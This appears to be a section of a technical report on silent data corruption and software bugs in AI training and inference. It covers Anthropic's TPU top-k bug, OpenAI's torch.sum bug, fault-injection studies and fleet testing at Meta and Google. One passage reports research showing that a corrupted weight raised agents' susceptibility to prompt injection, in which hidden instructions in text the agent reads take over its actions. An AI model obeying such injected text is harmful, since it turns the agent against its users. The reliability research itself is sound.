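Correct software can cause many servers to fail at once. At Google, a large data-analysis job began to give wrong answers after engineers made a small change to a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made the servers use some rarely used instructions more often. A few machines had cores that executed those instructions wrongly. The cores were probably defective before the change, but hardly any programs had used the defective part. Govindaraju explains that a defect may affect only specific components of a processor, so a small change in code can cause a large change in reliability.

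Suppose one server in 1,000 has such a core, and a company installs the new library on 50,000 servers. About 50 of them start returning wrong results at around the same time. The engineers will suspect the library, and going back to the old version will seem to confirm this because the errors will stop. A better test is to run the failing job on other machines with the new library. A software bug will usually cause errors there too, whereas a hardware defect affects only the machine that has it.

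A client who compared two randomly chosen servers would have been well protected. Both servers would have a bad core in only one case in a million. In about two cases in 1,000, only one server would have a bad core, and a referee with a sound chip would rule for the other server. The client would have noticed a sudden increase in disputes, nearly all of which ended with the right answer. Large jobs have less protection because if each server spreads the job over 100 machines, both groups of machines include at least one bad core in about 0.9% of jobs.

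### Anthropic's missing tokens

A software bug is more dangerous to the client because it can make healthy chips produce wrong results. Anthropic published a detailed example in September 2025, after users had complained for weeks about Claude's answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the complaints to three separate bugs, one of which was in XLA, the compiler for Google's AI chips (TPUs).

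A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Claude's software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. At a setting called temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable token. Finding the most probable tokens means sorting a long list, which the chips have to do together because the model is spread over tens of them.

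Anthropic first had trouble with this step in December 2024, when its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same most probable token ran at different precisions.

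As a simplified example, suppose that the most probable token has probability 0.4012. One operation finds this maximum in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least as high. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format can only represent numbers about 0.002 apart, so it stores 0.4012 as 0.4004. This is below the 32-bit maximum, so the software discards the most probable token.

Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch in precision, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

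Approximate top-k finds the *k* largest numbers in a list without sorting the whole list. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes a 2022 method that divides the list into equal chunks, takes the largest number from each, and sorts only those. With 1,000 chunks, it misses the second-largest number about one time in 1,000, when that number is in the same chunk as the largest. It never misses the largest number, which is always the largest in its chunk. Anthropic had accepted the approximation because it expected errors only among improbable tokens. On TPUs, however, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token.

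The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A defective chip can behave much the same way, so an error that comes and goes doesn't prove that the hardware is at fault.

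### How long it lasted, and why the tests missed it

McAllister says that Anthropic deployed the faulty code on 25 August and withdrew it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, on 4 September. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 26 August to 5 September. Both periods are ten days, a little shorter than the "almost two weeks" in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic withdrew the code on 12 September from Claude Opus 3, which it thinks the bug probably also affected. It could not reproduce the bug on a third model, Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

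Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change the score on a test question. The scores are also noisy. If a bug lowered a model's score from 80% to 79%, each run would need about 12,800 questions for the drop to reach two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported.

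InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. He noted that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed its results. His criticism is fair, because a direct test of top-k fails on a single wrong token, whereas a benchmark can reveal the bug only through its effect on whole answers. The direct test would still have needed a batch size that triggered the bug.

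Anthropic also runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs and on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and it aims for the same quality on all three platforms. Running the same request on two platforms and comparing the results could have made the bug easier to find, since the engineers' short program for reproducing it gave correct results on a CPU. But McAllister does not mention any routine check of this kind. The engineers instead received conflicting complaints, because each of the three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler bug did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, but this is weak evidence about the hardware, since those services may also have run different software.

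### What two copies of Claude would have shown

Ordinary requests to Claude are hard to compare because the software picks tokens at random. If a client had sent the same prompt to two TPU servers at temperature zero, the bug might have affected only one of them, since the batch size depends on how many other customers are using each server. The client would then have seen different answers.

Refereed delegation would have removed this protection, because the client would have had to fix the batch size and the order of operations. Two TPU servers using the same compiler would then probably have dropped the same token and continued with the same wrong one, without a dispute.

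A TPU server and a GPU server would have disagreed at the top-k step, and a referee using a CPU could have ruled for the GPU server. But healthy machines of different types may also disagree because they round differently, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. An approximate operation can also have more than one acceptable result, so the program would have to specify exact top-k or a particular approximation before the referee could determine which server was wrong.

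Another of the three bugs shows how a provider can make two requests fail together. Anthropic was sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this happened to 16% of requests. If each request had been routed independently, two copies would both have gone to the wrong servers 2.6% of the time. But the routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. If a second copy always followed the first, both would go to the wrong servers 16% of the time, and the client would learn nothing by asking again.

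The remaining bug, a configuration error on TPU servers, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A client could have noticed these characters without comparing the answer with one from a second server.

### OpenAI's summation bug

OpenAI's engineers found a bug in PyTorch while training GPT-4.5, a large language model, and described the search in a 2025 video. The training program was crashing about once every hundred or thousand steps, a rate that one engineer, quoted by Lockwood, called easy to dismiss. There were also several other problems with apparently unrelated symptoms, including wrong results as well as crashes, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025).

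When the team voted on the most likely cause, the correct explanation, a bug in PyTorch's `torch.sum` function for adding up numbers, got the fewest votes. Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, says that the engineers had first suspected their own, more complicated code. Most of the training ran on code that OpenAI had written in Triton, with PyTorch's own operations used only in some less important cases. With certain distributions of data, `torch.sum` took a code path that most users never reach and accessed the wrong part of memory. Correcting the bug fixed all the outstanding problems.

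Programmers tend to trust a function as basic as addition because so many people use it, but those people mostly test the common paths. If a bug affects one call in a billion, a student who makes a million calls has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it, while a company that makes a trillion calls should expect to hit it about a thousand times.

If a client had delegated this training run to two servers with the same version of PyTorch, both would have reached the faulty path at the same step, because they had the same data. If the wrong part of memory held the same values on both servers, their wrong sums would match and no dispute would follow. If the values differed, the servers would disagree, or one might crash.

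In a dispute of this kind, the referee should check both servers' answers so that it can reject both if necessary. If it checks only server A's, it might add the numbers correctly, see that A's sum is wrong, and accept server B's by elimination even though B's is wrong too. As with the Pentium's division bug, the referee also needs its own way of doing the calculation.

### How many such bugs are there?

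PyTorch's developers regularly deal with bugs like these. Li and colleagues examined 296 reports that the developers had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and in 57 of those the compiled model gave incorrect output without an error message. Crashes were only slightly more common.

Li and colleagues started with 2,542 closed reports from two years that mentioned torch.compile. They removed requests for help, duplicates, other kinds of bug and cases without a clear cause, which left 116 confirmed wrong-result bugs. About 38% were in how the compiler translated individual operations, often with unusual settings or extreme values. A third were in memory management, and a fifth were in the recorded graph.

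The most common type, with 25 cases, involved operations that change data in place. A program can have two names for the same memory, for example one for a whole table and one for its first row. If the program adds 1 to the row, the table should change as well. A compiler that fails to account for the shared memory may leave the table with its old values.

In one high-priority bug, torch.compile padded the rows of a matrix product and could then give the user's code the wrong row spacing. If rows of three numbers are padded to four but the code receives a spacing of three, it reads the padding after the first row as the start of the second.

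Li and colleagues cite a bug in torch.compile that kept OLMo, an open language model, from training properly. A client who delegated that run to two servers with the same compiler would probably have received the same bad model from both. But some compiler bugs can make servers disagree because they depend on a server's history. Five of the 116 caused the compiler to reuse an old graph after the model had changed, so a server that had been running for days might give a wrong result where a newly started one would not. The cuBLAS bug that NVIDIA patched in CUDA 13.0 would also have made two servers disagree in many cases, since it depended on what else was running on the GPU.

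These numbers do not show how likely a given job is to go wrong. The study counts a bug that appears only with unusual settings the same as one that breaks a common operation, and it includes only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and explained.

### Finding the bugs by comparison

Researchers can look for compiler bugs by running the same model with and without the compiler, or with two different compilers, and comparing the outputs. Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on known torch.compile bugs. Together the tools found 33.8% of the bugs. They found none of the bugs in the recorded graph, because their tests lacked the kinds of Python code that trigger them. Li and colleagues then built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble past bugs. It found 23 new wrong-result bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked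 14 as high priority.

*TTrace* (2025) applies the idea to training on many GPUs. Its tool compares intermediate results with those of a trusted single-device version, allowing for rounding differences. The paper reproduced 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA packages for training large models, and the tool detected all of them. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed.

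Some of these bugs come from a missing exchange of data between GPUs. Suppose four GPUs are adding up a list and their partial sums are 1, 2, 3 and 4. They should exchange these sums and all continue with 10, but if the program leaves out the exchange, each GPU continues with its own partial sum. Every chip has added correctly, so testing the chips would not reveal the bug. A second group of four GPUs running the same package would make the same mistake, but a single GPU adding up the whole list would get 10.

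Tests of the model alone miss most errors of this kind. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a PyTorch model before training begins. Its evaluation includes 18 silent training errors collected by the developers of another tool, TrainCheck. No such check could catch 15 of them, because they were in the surrounding software, such as the compiler or the code that coordinates the GPUs. One involved data lost in transfers between GPUs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a client who has tested a model carefully still knows little about the software that will run it.

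One of the 15 errors was in the user's own program, which did not clear the corrections from one training step before calculating the next. If a client delegates a program with this mistake, every honest server will run it as written, so using different chips, libraries or compilers will not make the servers disagree about it.

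## What happens when a defective chip trains or serves a model?

A library bug causes errors on many machines because they all run the library. A defective chip is in only one machine, but when that machine helps train an AI model, its errors can reach all the others.

### How one chip's error reaches every copy

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, which runs the model on some text and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which a program called the optimizer uses to update the weights.

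In data-parallel training, many GPUs hold copies of the same weights, and each processes different text. The GPUs average their gradients, and every copy applies the same update. Suppose four GPUs calculate gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for one weight, with an average of 0.2. If the last GPU is defective and returns 200.3, the average becomes 50.2. In the simplest form of training, all four GPUs then change the weight by 251 times the correct amount. In general, an error of size *e* on one of *N* GPUs adds *e*/*N* to the gradient that every copy uses.

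According to Meta, the GPUs exchange the corrupted values as if they were true. The four copies still have identical weights after the step, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparing the gradients before averaging doesn't show whether one is corrupted either, because they differ anyway when each GPU has different text. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out this gap in a proposal to compare checksums of the weights. The checksums can catch a GPU that applies the update wrongly, because only that GPU's copy is affected, but they miss an error that entered the average.

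Some errors are easier to notice. If a GPU produces a "not a number" value (NaN), every sum that includes it is also NaN. After one exchange between GPUs, all copies of the model contain NaNs, and the whole run may halt.

When training ends, the operator copies the saved weights to every server that will run the model. The chip's error is then in every copy, so comparing the outputs of two servers won't reveal it. The client would have had a better chance of detecting it by delegating the training to two providers, because the defective chip would have taken part in only one run.

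### Fifteen defective machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence of what such errors do in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC with a healthy machine. Some of the 15 had passed the tests at first and failed only after use in training. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with a compiler that fixed the order of operations. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference within a pair was due to SDC.

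The first experiment looked at the two main parts of each layer in a language model. These are attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After each part, the researchers compared the two machines' results and replaced the defective machine's with the healthy machine's, so errors could not build up. Three defective machines made no errors. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward pass of attention, while seven others got fewer than one in 100 million wrong. The errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches.

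In the second experiment, errors could build up within a training step, but the researchers reset the weights after each one. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size and stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15 machines.

The third experiment left the errors uncorrected. The loss on every defective machine stayed almost identical to that on its healthy partner, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine matched its partner exactly for about 450 steps, then began to make errors and drifted away quickly. Most of the machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an SDC mainly pushes training onto a slightly different path, and that the training process itself then drives the two paths further apart.

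A client would therefore learn almost nothing about these errors from the loss alone. Comparing the final weights bit by bit would catch nearly all of them, but the client would also reject many models that are just as good as the one trained on healthy hardware.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, by training it further for particular tasks. On CosmosQA, a set of reading questions, the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right, and 14 of the defective machines' models got between 89.7% and 90.8%. The remaining model got none right. The loss had jumped during training on three machines. It had time to recover on two of them, but on the third, which produced the failed model, the jump came near the end. That same machine produced normal models for two other sets of questions, so one good result from a defective machine is little reason to trust its next result.

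Models with similar scores can still give different answers. On a set of mathematics questions, up to 42% of the answers from a model trained on a defective machine differed from those of the model trained on a healthy one. Retraining on a healthy machine with the data in a different random order changed 57% of the answers. In most cases, then, the hardware errors affected the model no more than the order of the data, which is an arbitrary choice in every training run.

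Ma and colleagues got these results by training each model entirely on one machine, and did not test what happens when a defective machine is one of many. Measuring the errors also changed how often they occurred. One machine produced a wrong gradient at every step when the researchers synchronised it once per step, but hardly any errors when they synchronised it after each part of each layer. They think the extra pauses kept the chip less busy.

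### Which injected errors fade and which last

Defective machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose which errors those machines make. Three studies in 2026 therefore deliberately introduced errors into training runs on healthy GPUs.

Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU, and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. The numbers were in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the significant digits. Flipping a digit bit changes a number by at most half. Flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1, counting from *j* = 0, multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrainSDC*. In a first test on the smallest model, only large changes to the exponent had a measurable effect:

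| Exponent bit flipped | Number grows by a factor of | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2, 4 or 16 | None measurable |
| 3 or 4 | 256 or 65,536 | Higher loss |
| 5, 6 or 7 | More than 4 billion | NaN |

Nearly all the damage to the loss came from errors in the backward pass. The gradient's overall size was normally about 2, but some errors raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Training software usually guards against this with gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its size exceeds a limit, in this case 1. Clipping prevents a huge update but also shrinks the correct part of the gradient. If an error of size 1,000 is added to a correct gradient of size 2, clipping divides everything by about 1,000, which reduces the correct part to a size of about 0.002. If the size is infinite, every gradient becomes zero. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that one chip in a data-parallel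 run could in this way waste the work thousands of others did in that step, though they did not test this.

The harm depended strongly on how often errors occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without errors and 7.38 with one type of error in every step. The loss was 4.77 when that error occurred in one step out of ten, and 4.33 when it occurred in one out of a hundred. At one in a thousand, the error made no measurable difference.

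In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected the most harmful kinds of error, about one every hundred steps, with each lasting one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. On average, each error set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Automatically repeating suspicious steps brought the loss back to normal and added about 1% to the running time. However, the researchers switched the errors off during the repeats, whereas a defective chip might produce the same error again.

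Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, used more realistic errors. They simulated permanently stuck circuits in the actual design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 million and 355 million weights. They completed 7,664 training runs and judged each by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. The smaller model's runs ended as follows in three number formats:

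| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

A crash is safer for a client than a damaged model, because a crash is obvious. FP8 runs crashed most often but hardly ever produced a damaged model. FP16 runs were the most likely to produce one. When errors occurred at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but in the worst 5% of runs it was 192 or more.

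Errors in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but errors in 5% or more did. Errors that began early in training did more harm than later ones. In some runs, the weights drifted while the loss looked normal, as on Ma and colleagues' machines. Versions of the larger model that had drifted this way scored lower than normal on two language tests. Changing the random order of the data can also lower a score, so a small drop is only weak evidence of damage.

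The two studies disagree about the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward-pass errors were among the most harmful, with crash rates of around 60% when errors were frequent. Errors in weight gradients did little harm, which they attribute partly to averaging across 16 GPUs, which reduces one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because in plain data-parallel training the effects of a forward error are averaged too. A forward error also enters many later calculations, whereas a wrong weight gradient affects only one weight. The kind of error probably matters too, since Altenbernd and colleagues altered the inputs to individual multiplications, while Tyagi and colleagues often corrupted whole groups of results.

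*TrainSDC* suggests that the effect of an error depends on which part of the forward pass it corrupts. Xia and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 135 million weights, and in 1% of the steps they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers. In attention, the model compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others to decide how much to use each token's "value". Errors in queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first, but were among those that left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in the values or the feed-forward network made the loss jump, but most of the effect faded.

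Attention compares each query with the keys and turns the results into shares that add up to 1, so a huge error in a query can't produce a huge output. It can still make the model attend to the wrong tokens and so learn the wrong thing. A monitor that looks for jumps in the loss would therefore miss some errors with lasting effects, though it would catch many whose effects fade.

In the backward pass, the damage was similar wherever the error occurred. Most gradients are tiny, and their higher exponent bits are often 0, so flipping a bit tends to make them larger. To reduce this effect, Xia and colleagues multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divided the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. The scaled gradients have more exponent bits set to 1, and flipping one of these to 0 makes the number smaller. In tests on Llama 3.2-1B, ten wrong values per error raised perplexity by 4.04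 without protection and by 0.07 with scaling.

With 100,000 wrong values per error, scaling alone was not enough. Xia and colleagues also calculated the queries and keys twice and watched for sudden changes in the size of other results. Together these measures kept perplexity within 0.18 of normal on both Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. But both calculations of the queries and keys ran on the same GPU, so a permanent defect could escape this check.

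### What injected errors cannot show about real defects

Injection experiments measure the harm done by errors that researchers deliberately introduce, but not how often real chips make those errors. Altenbernd and colleagues call their error rates a stress test because the rates are far higher than those companies have reported for large training runs.

The injected errors may also differ in kind from those that real defects cause. Xia and colleagues flipped randomly chosen bits, whereas Alibaba's defective processors kept flipping the same ones. Tyagi and colleagues took their error patterns from simulated circuits but had to choose how often each defect would cause an error. The errors may also have been injected in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues applied a mathematical check to the matrix multiplications on their defective machines, and it regularly flagged errors on only one of them.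 Altenbernd and colleagues, who injected their own errors into the multiplication circuits, take this as a sign that most of the defects were elsewhere. That inference is uncertain, because the check used 32-bit numbers and may not have triggered the same defects as the 16-bit training.

Real errors were also much milder in the one study that measured them, with gradients off by 5.1% at worst. Meta says that training's natural resilience is inadequate in most realistic cases, but it gives no measurements to support this. The published experiments are more encouraging about rare errors, but they involve small models or single machines, and none shows what a defective chip does over months in a run with thousands of GPUs.

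### Wrong arithmetic and wrong weights in a model that serves users

When a finished model answers users, the effect of an error depends on whether it is in one server's arithmetic or in the weights:

| Source of the error | Answers affected | Do two servers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on one server | Some of that server's answers | Yes, when the error changes the answer |
| A weight in one server's memory | Potentially all of that server's answers until it reloads the model | Yes, when the error changes the answer |
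| A weight in the shared file | Potentially all answers from every server | No |

Arithmetic errors should affect few answers on most defective chips. Google's median rate for defective accelerators is one error per 1,090 hours. If a server handles one answer at a time and spends ten seconds on each, that is about one error per 390,000 answers. A chip that errs often can still do a lot of damage, because one server may answer thousands of people. A wrong weight, unlike an arithmetic error, is present for every answer.

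In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million errors into language models, one per answer, to measure the harm each caused. Scores fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. Accuracy scores understated the loss of text quality. Flipping two bits in a weight generally did more harm than an arithmetic error.

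Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models on 13 tasks in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. An error in a weight does more harm than a single arithmetic error because the model reuses its weights for every token it writes. If an arithmetic error doesn't change the current token, the rest of the answer often comes out normally. Without errors, the models solved 42.4% of the problems on a programming test. An arithmetic error while the model was reading the question reduced this to 40.2%, and an error in a weight reduced it to 38.2%.

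Arithmetic errors did more harm when the first token was the whole answer. On yes-or-no questions, an arithmetic error while the model was generating the first token lowered the average score from 83.7% to 79.5%, while a weight error at that point lowered it only to 83.1%. In one model, flipping the highest exponent bit reduced the score on these questions to 62.8%, but flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

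Recommendation models are vulnerable too. Meta (2024) found that one flipped bit in the final layers of such a model made about four in every 1,000 results wrong.

An AI agent, which takes actions and reacts to their results, can sometimes recover from an error. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in a single weight of models with 27 to 30 billion weights. On a test of smart-home commands, one model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Across three tests, the same model wrote 38% more tokens, mostly because it sometimes got stuck repeating one token. When agents issued a badly formed command, they detected the error and still completed the task in up to 26% of cases. Some errors were harder to spot because the agent wrote fluently and issued a valid command with the wrong number.

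One of these errors also made a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31% to 43%, and in one workplace-chat setting from 57% to 92%, while the agent did its ordinary tasks as well as before. This is a worst case, since Rubey and colleagues chose the error because it had already caused a failure, and the average over all their random errors showed almost no change. It is still worrying for a client who relies on replicas, because if the wrong weight were in the shared file, every server would have the same weakness.

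### Why random answers hide the problem

Because language models usually pick tokens at random, a client who gets different answers from two servers can't tell whether the cause is a defective chip or chance. An operator has the same difficulty telling whether a damaged file has changed the model's answers.

Both problems become easier if the software always picks the most probable token, or if every server uses the same sequence of random numbers. Huang and colleagues switched off random sampling so they could compare runs with and without errors. The blog post *Silent Data Corruption Meets Stochastic Software* (2026) recommends doing the same on a set of fixed prompts, and keeping the results independent of how many requests a server handles together. If one server then gives a different answer, the operator has evidence of a fault.

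Two servers can produce identical text from different calculations. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.6 and the next 0.3, an error that lowers the first to 0.59 doesn't change the answer. Comparing the probabilities, or hashes of the servers' internal states, reveals more errors than comparing the text.

An operator can use repeatable answers to detect damage to the shared file only if there are answers from before the damage to compare them with. If the error happened during training, no such answers exist because the finished model has been wrong from the start. The operator would have to repeat the affected part of the training on healthy chips.

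## How are chips tested before and between jobs?

An operator can repeat part of a training run on healthy chips only if it knows which chips are healthy. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), Dixit, Boyle and colleagues describe six stages at which Meta and its suppliers look for faults:

| Stage | What engineers test | Duration | Cost of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulated models of the chip | Months to a couple of years | Low, since the design can still change |
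| First samples | A few real chips | Weeks to months | A new version of the chip |
| Factory | Every chip | Minutes | Remaking the chip |
| Assembly into racks | Complete servers | A few days to a week | Rebuilding the rack |
| Arrival at the data centre | Racks connected to the network | Hours to a couple of days | A difficult diagnosis |
| Service | Servers doing real work | Short tests, repeated for years | Lost working time and possibly corrupted data |

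The first two stages are the best chance to find design bugs. From the factory onward, tests are mostly meant to find chips that differ from the design.

Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes in the factory. Giving each of a million chips an extra hour of testing would occupy 114 test machines for a year, if each machine tested one chip at a time. Meta says the vendor's testing takes a few hours, but that figure covers servers as well as chips.

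Testing used to end when a server went into service. After that, operators relied on the hardware to report its own errors.

### Why factory tests miss slow circuits

Factories use two kinds of test. In a scan test, the equipment loads chosen bits directly into the chip's flip-flops, runs the chip's logic briefly, and reads the results back from the flip-flops. In a functional test, the chip runs a program, as it would for a customer.

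Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing*, explain why both kinds of test can miss a circuit that is only slightly slow. On a 3-gigahertz chip, a signal has 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to arrive. Suppose a defect delays one gate by 40 picoseconds. If a path through that gate normally takes 200 picoseconds, the signal now takes 240 and still arrives in time, but on a longer path that normally takes 310, it takes 350 and arrives too late. A scan test that uses the shorter path will pass the chip.

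The usual scan tests for delays don't favour the longest paths. Testing every path would take too long, and the longest path can change with voltage and clock speed. Factory equipment also holds voltage and temperature steady, whereas a chip in a data centre has brief voltage drops and hot spots. Functional tests can recreate those conditions, but they cover only a tiny share of the programs customers run, and experts often have to write them by hand.

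When a scan test finds a defect, it is often by luck. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for defects that do not depend on timing, the bits the test method deliberately sets account for less than 10% of detections, and the rest are by-products of other bits in the test.

Some chips can now repeat scan tests in the data centre, where there is more time. They read the test patterns from ordinary flash storage instead of a factory machine, so the operator can add new patterns later. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of this. One published design added 1% to the chip's area and power use and slowed programs by 3% during testing. Mitra and colleagues think scan tests could catch many more defective chips with better patterns and a wider range of voltages and clock speeds. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that engineers know too little about the missed defects to say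 which patterns would work.

### Where Google catches its defective machines

Google has published a breakdown for one server platform that it uses in large numbers:

| How Google caught the machine | Machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 1,099 | 29% |
| Forensics, based on crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
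| Checks in users' own software | 393 | 10% |

The tests before deployment lasted a few days. After deployment, Google tests machines in spare moments, or when they are running no jobs or awaiting repair. Together, these tests caught 41% of the defective machines, and Google noticed the other 59% only after they malfunctioned during real work.

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed, so forensics might also have caught some of the machines that failed a test first. The table includes machines that crash without corrupting data. Forensics is well suited to finding those, so its share of machines with SDC may be smaller than 49%.

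A few days of testing finds so little partly because many defective chips rarely make errors. A chip that errs at Google's median rate, once per 1,220 hours of checking, has about a 4% chance of making an error in a two-day test. Other chips still work properly during the test and fail early in service. Alibaba's 90% for "pre-production" isn't comparable with Google's 12%, because Alibaba's figure includes the tests at reinstallation.

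### Meta's long tests and short tests

Meta tests its working servers in two ways. Fleetscanner tests a machine while it is out of service for another reason, such as a repair or a firmware upgrade. Meta has to move the machine's jobs elsewhere for this work anyway, so the test adds only some time. Ripple runs very short tests beside live jobs. Before using Ripple with a type of job, Meta measures how much the tests slow that job down and adjusts them to keep the slowdown below a limit.

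Dixit and colleagues compared the two methods on a large subset of one family of CPU defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | About a minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of the detected faults that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both found | About six months | About 15 days |

The average lengths follow from Meta's totals. Fleetscanner had run 68 million tests in 4 billion seconds over about three years, and Ripple was running 2.5 billion tests in 100 million seconds every month. Ripple was faster because it tested the whole fleet continually, while Fleetscanner had to wait for maintenance, which in 2022 happened about every 180 days on average. The two used similar amounts of machine time, since Fleetscanner's total averages about 110 million seconds a month.

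Fleetscanner's longer, more disruptive tests found faults that Ripple could not. Ripple found some faults that appeared only when a core switched rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work. The percentages count only faults that at least one method found, so Fleetscanner may miss more than 7% of defective chips despite its 93% figure. Dixit and colleagues also say that the split between the methods differs for other types of defect.

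According to Meta, by 2025 Fleetscanner tested the company's whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and Ripple did so within days. Both tools also test Meta's AI hardware, but Meta has not published separate results for it.

A chip that fails a test doesn't always go straight back to the manufacturer. Google puts suspect machines in a quarantine pool and tests them there, usually for weeks, at different voltages, temperatures and clock speeds. Alibaba normally retires the whole processor even if only one core is bad.

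### SiliFuzz: tests from an imitation processor

Processors are hard to write tests for because operators don't have the detailed designs of the ones they buy. Google's SiliFuzz works without those designs by using software that imitates part of a processor. Two examples are Unicorn, an emulator that executes a processor's instructions, and XED, which only decodes them.

SiliFuzz uses fuzzing, a method developed to find software bugs. It takes an existing test, changes it slightly at random, and runs the result on the emulator. SiliFuzz keeps the new test if it makes the emulator execute part of its own code that no earlier test reached. Serebryany and colleagues reason that tests reaching unusual code in an emulator may also reach unusual circuits in a real processor.

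SiliFuzz then turns each sequence of instructions into a "snapshot", which specifies the contents of the registers and memory at the start and the expected contents at the end. A very simple snapshot might put 2 and 3 in two registers, multiply them, and list 6 as the expected result. The expected contents are a reference result, the answer that a test compares with the chip's output. Google gets this result by running the snapshot on real machines, and discards any snapshot whose results vary, including between processor designs.

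In 2021 Google had about 500,000 snapshots, most with less than 100 bytes of instructions and a running time of microseconds. SiliFuzz tested machines in turn, taking over four logical cores for up to two minutes per session and covering the others in later sessions. Two logical cores usually share one physical core. Some defective machines failed almost at once, while others failed only after days of processor time. A full session uses eight minutes of processor time, so a machine that needs a day of processor time to fail would do so only after about 180 sessions.

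Google's other tools had not detected about 45% of the defective machines that SiliFuzz found. Serebryany and colleagues counted a machine as defective only if the same problem recurred on the same core over several days. This rule prevents false alarms from radiation but also excludes chips that fail very rarely.

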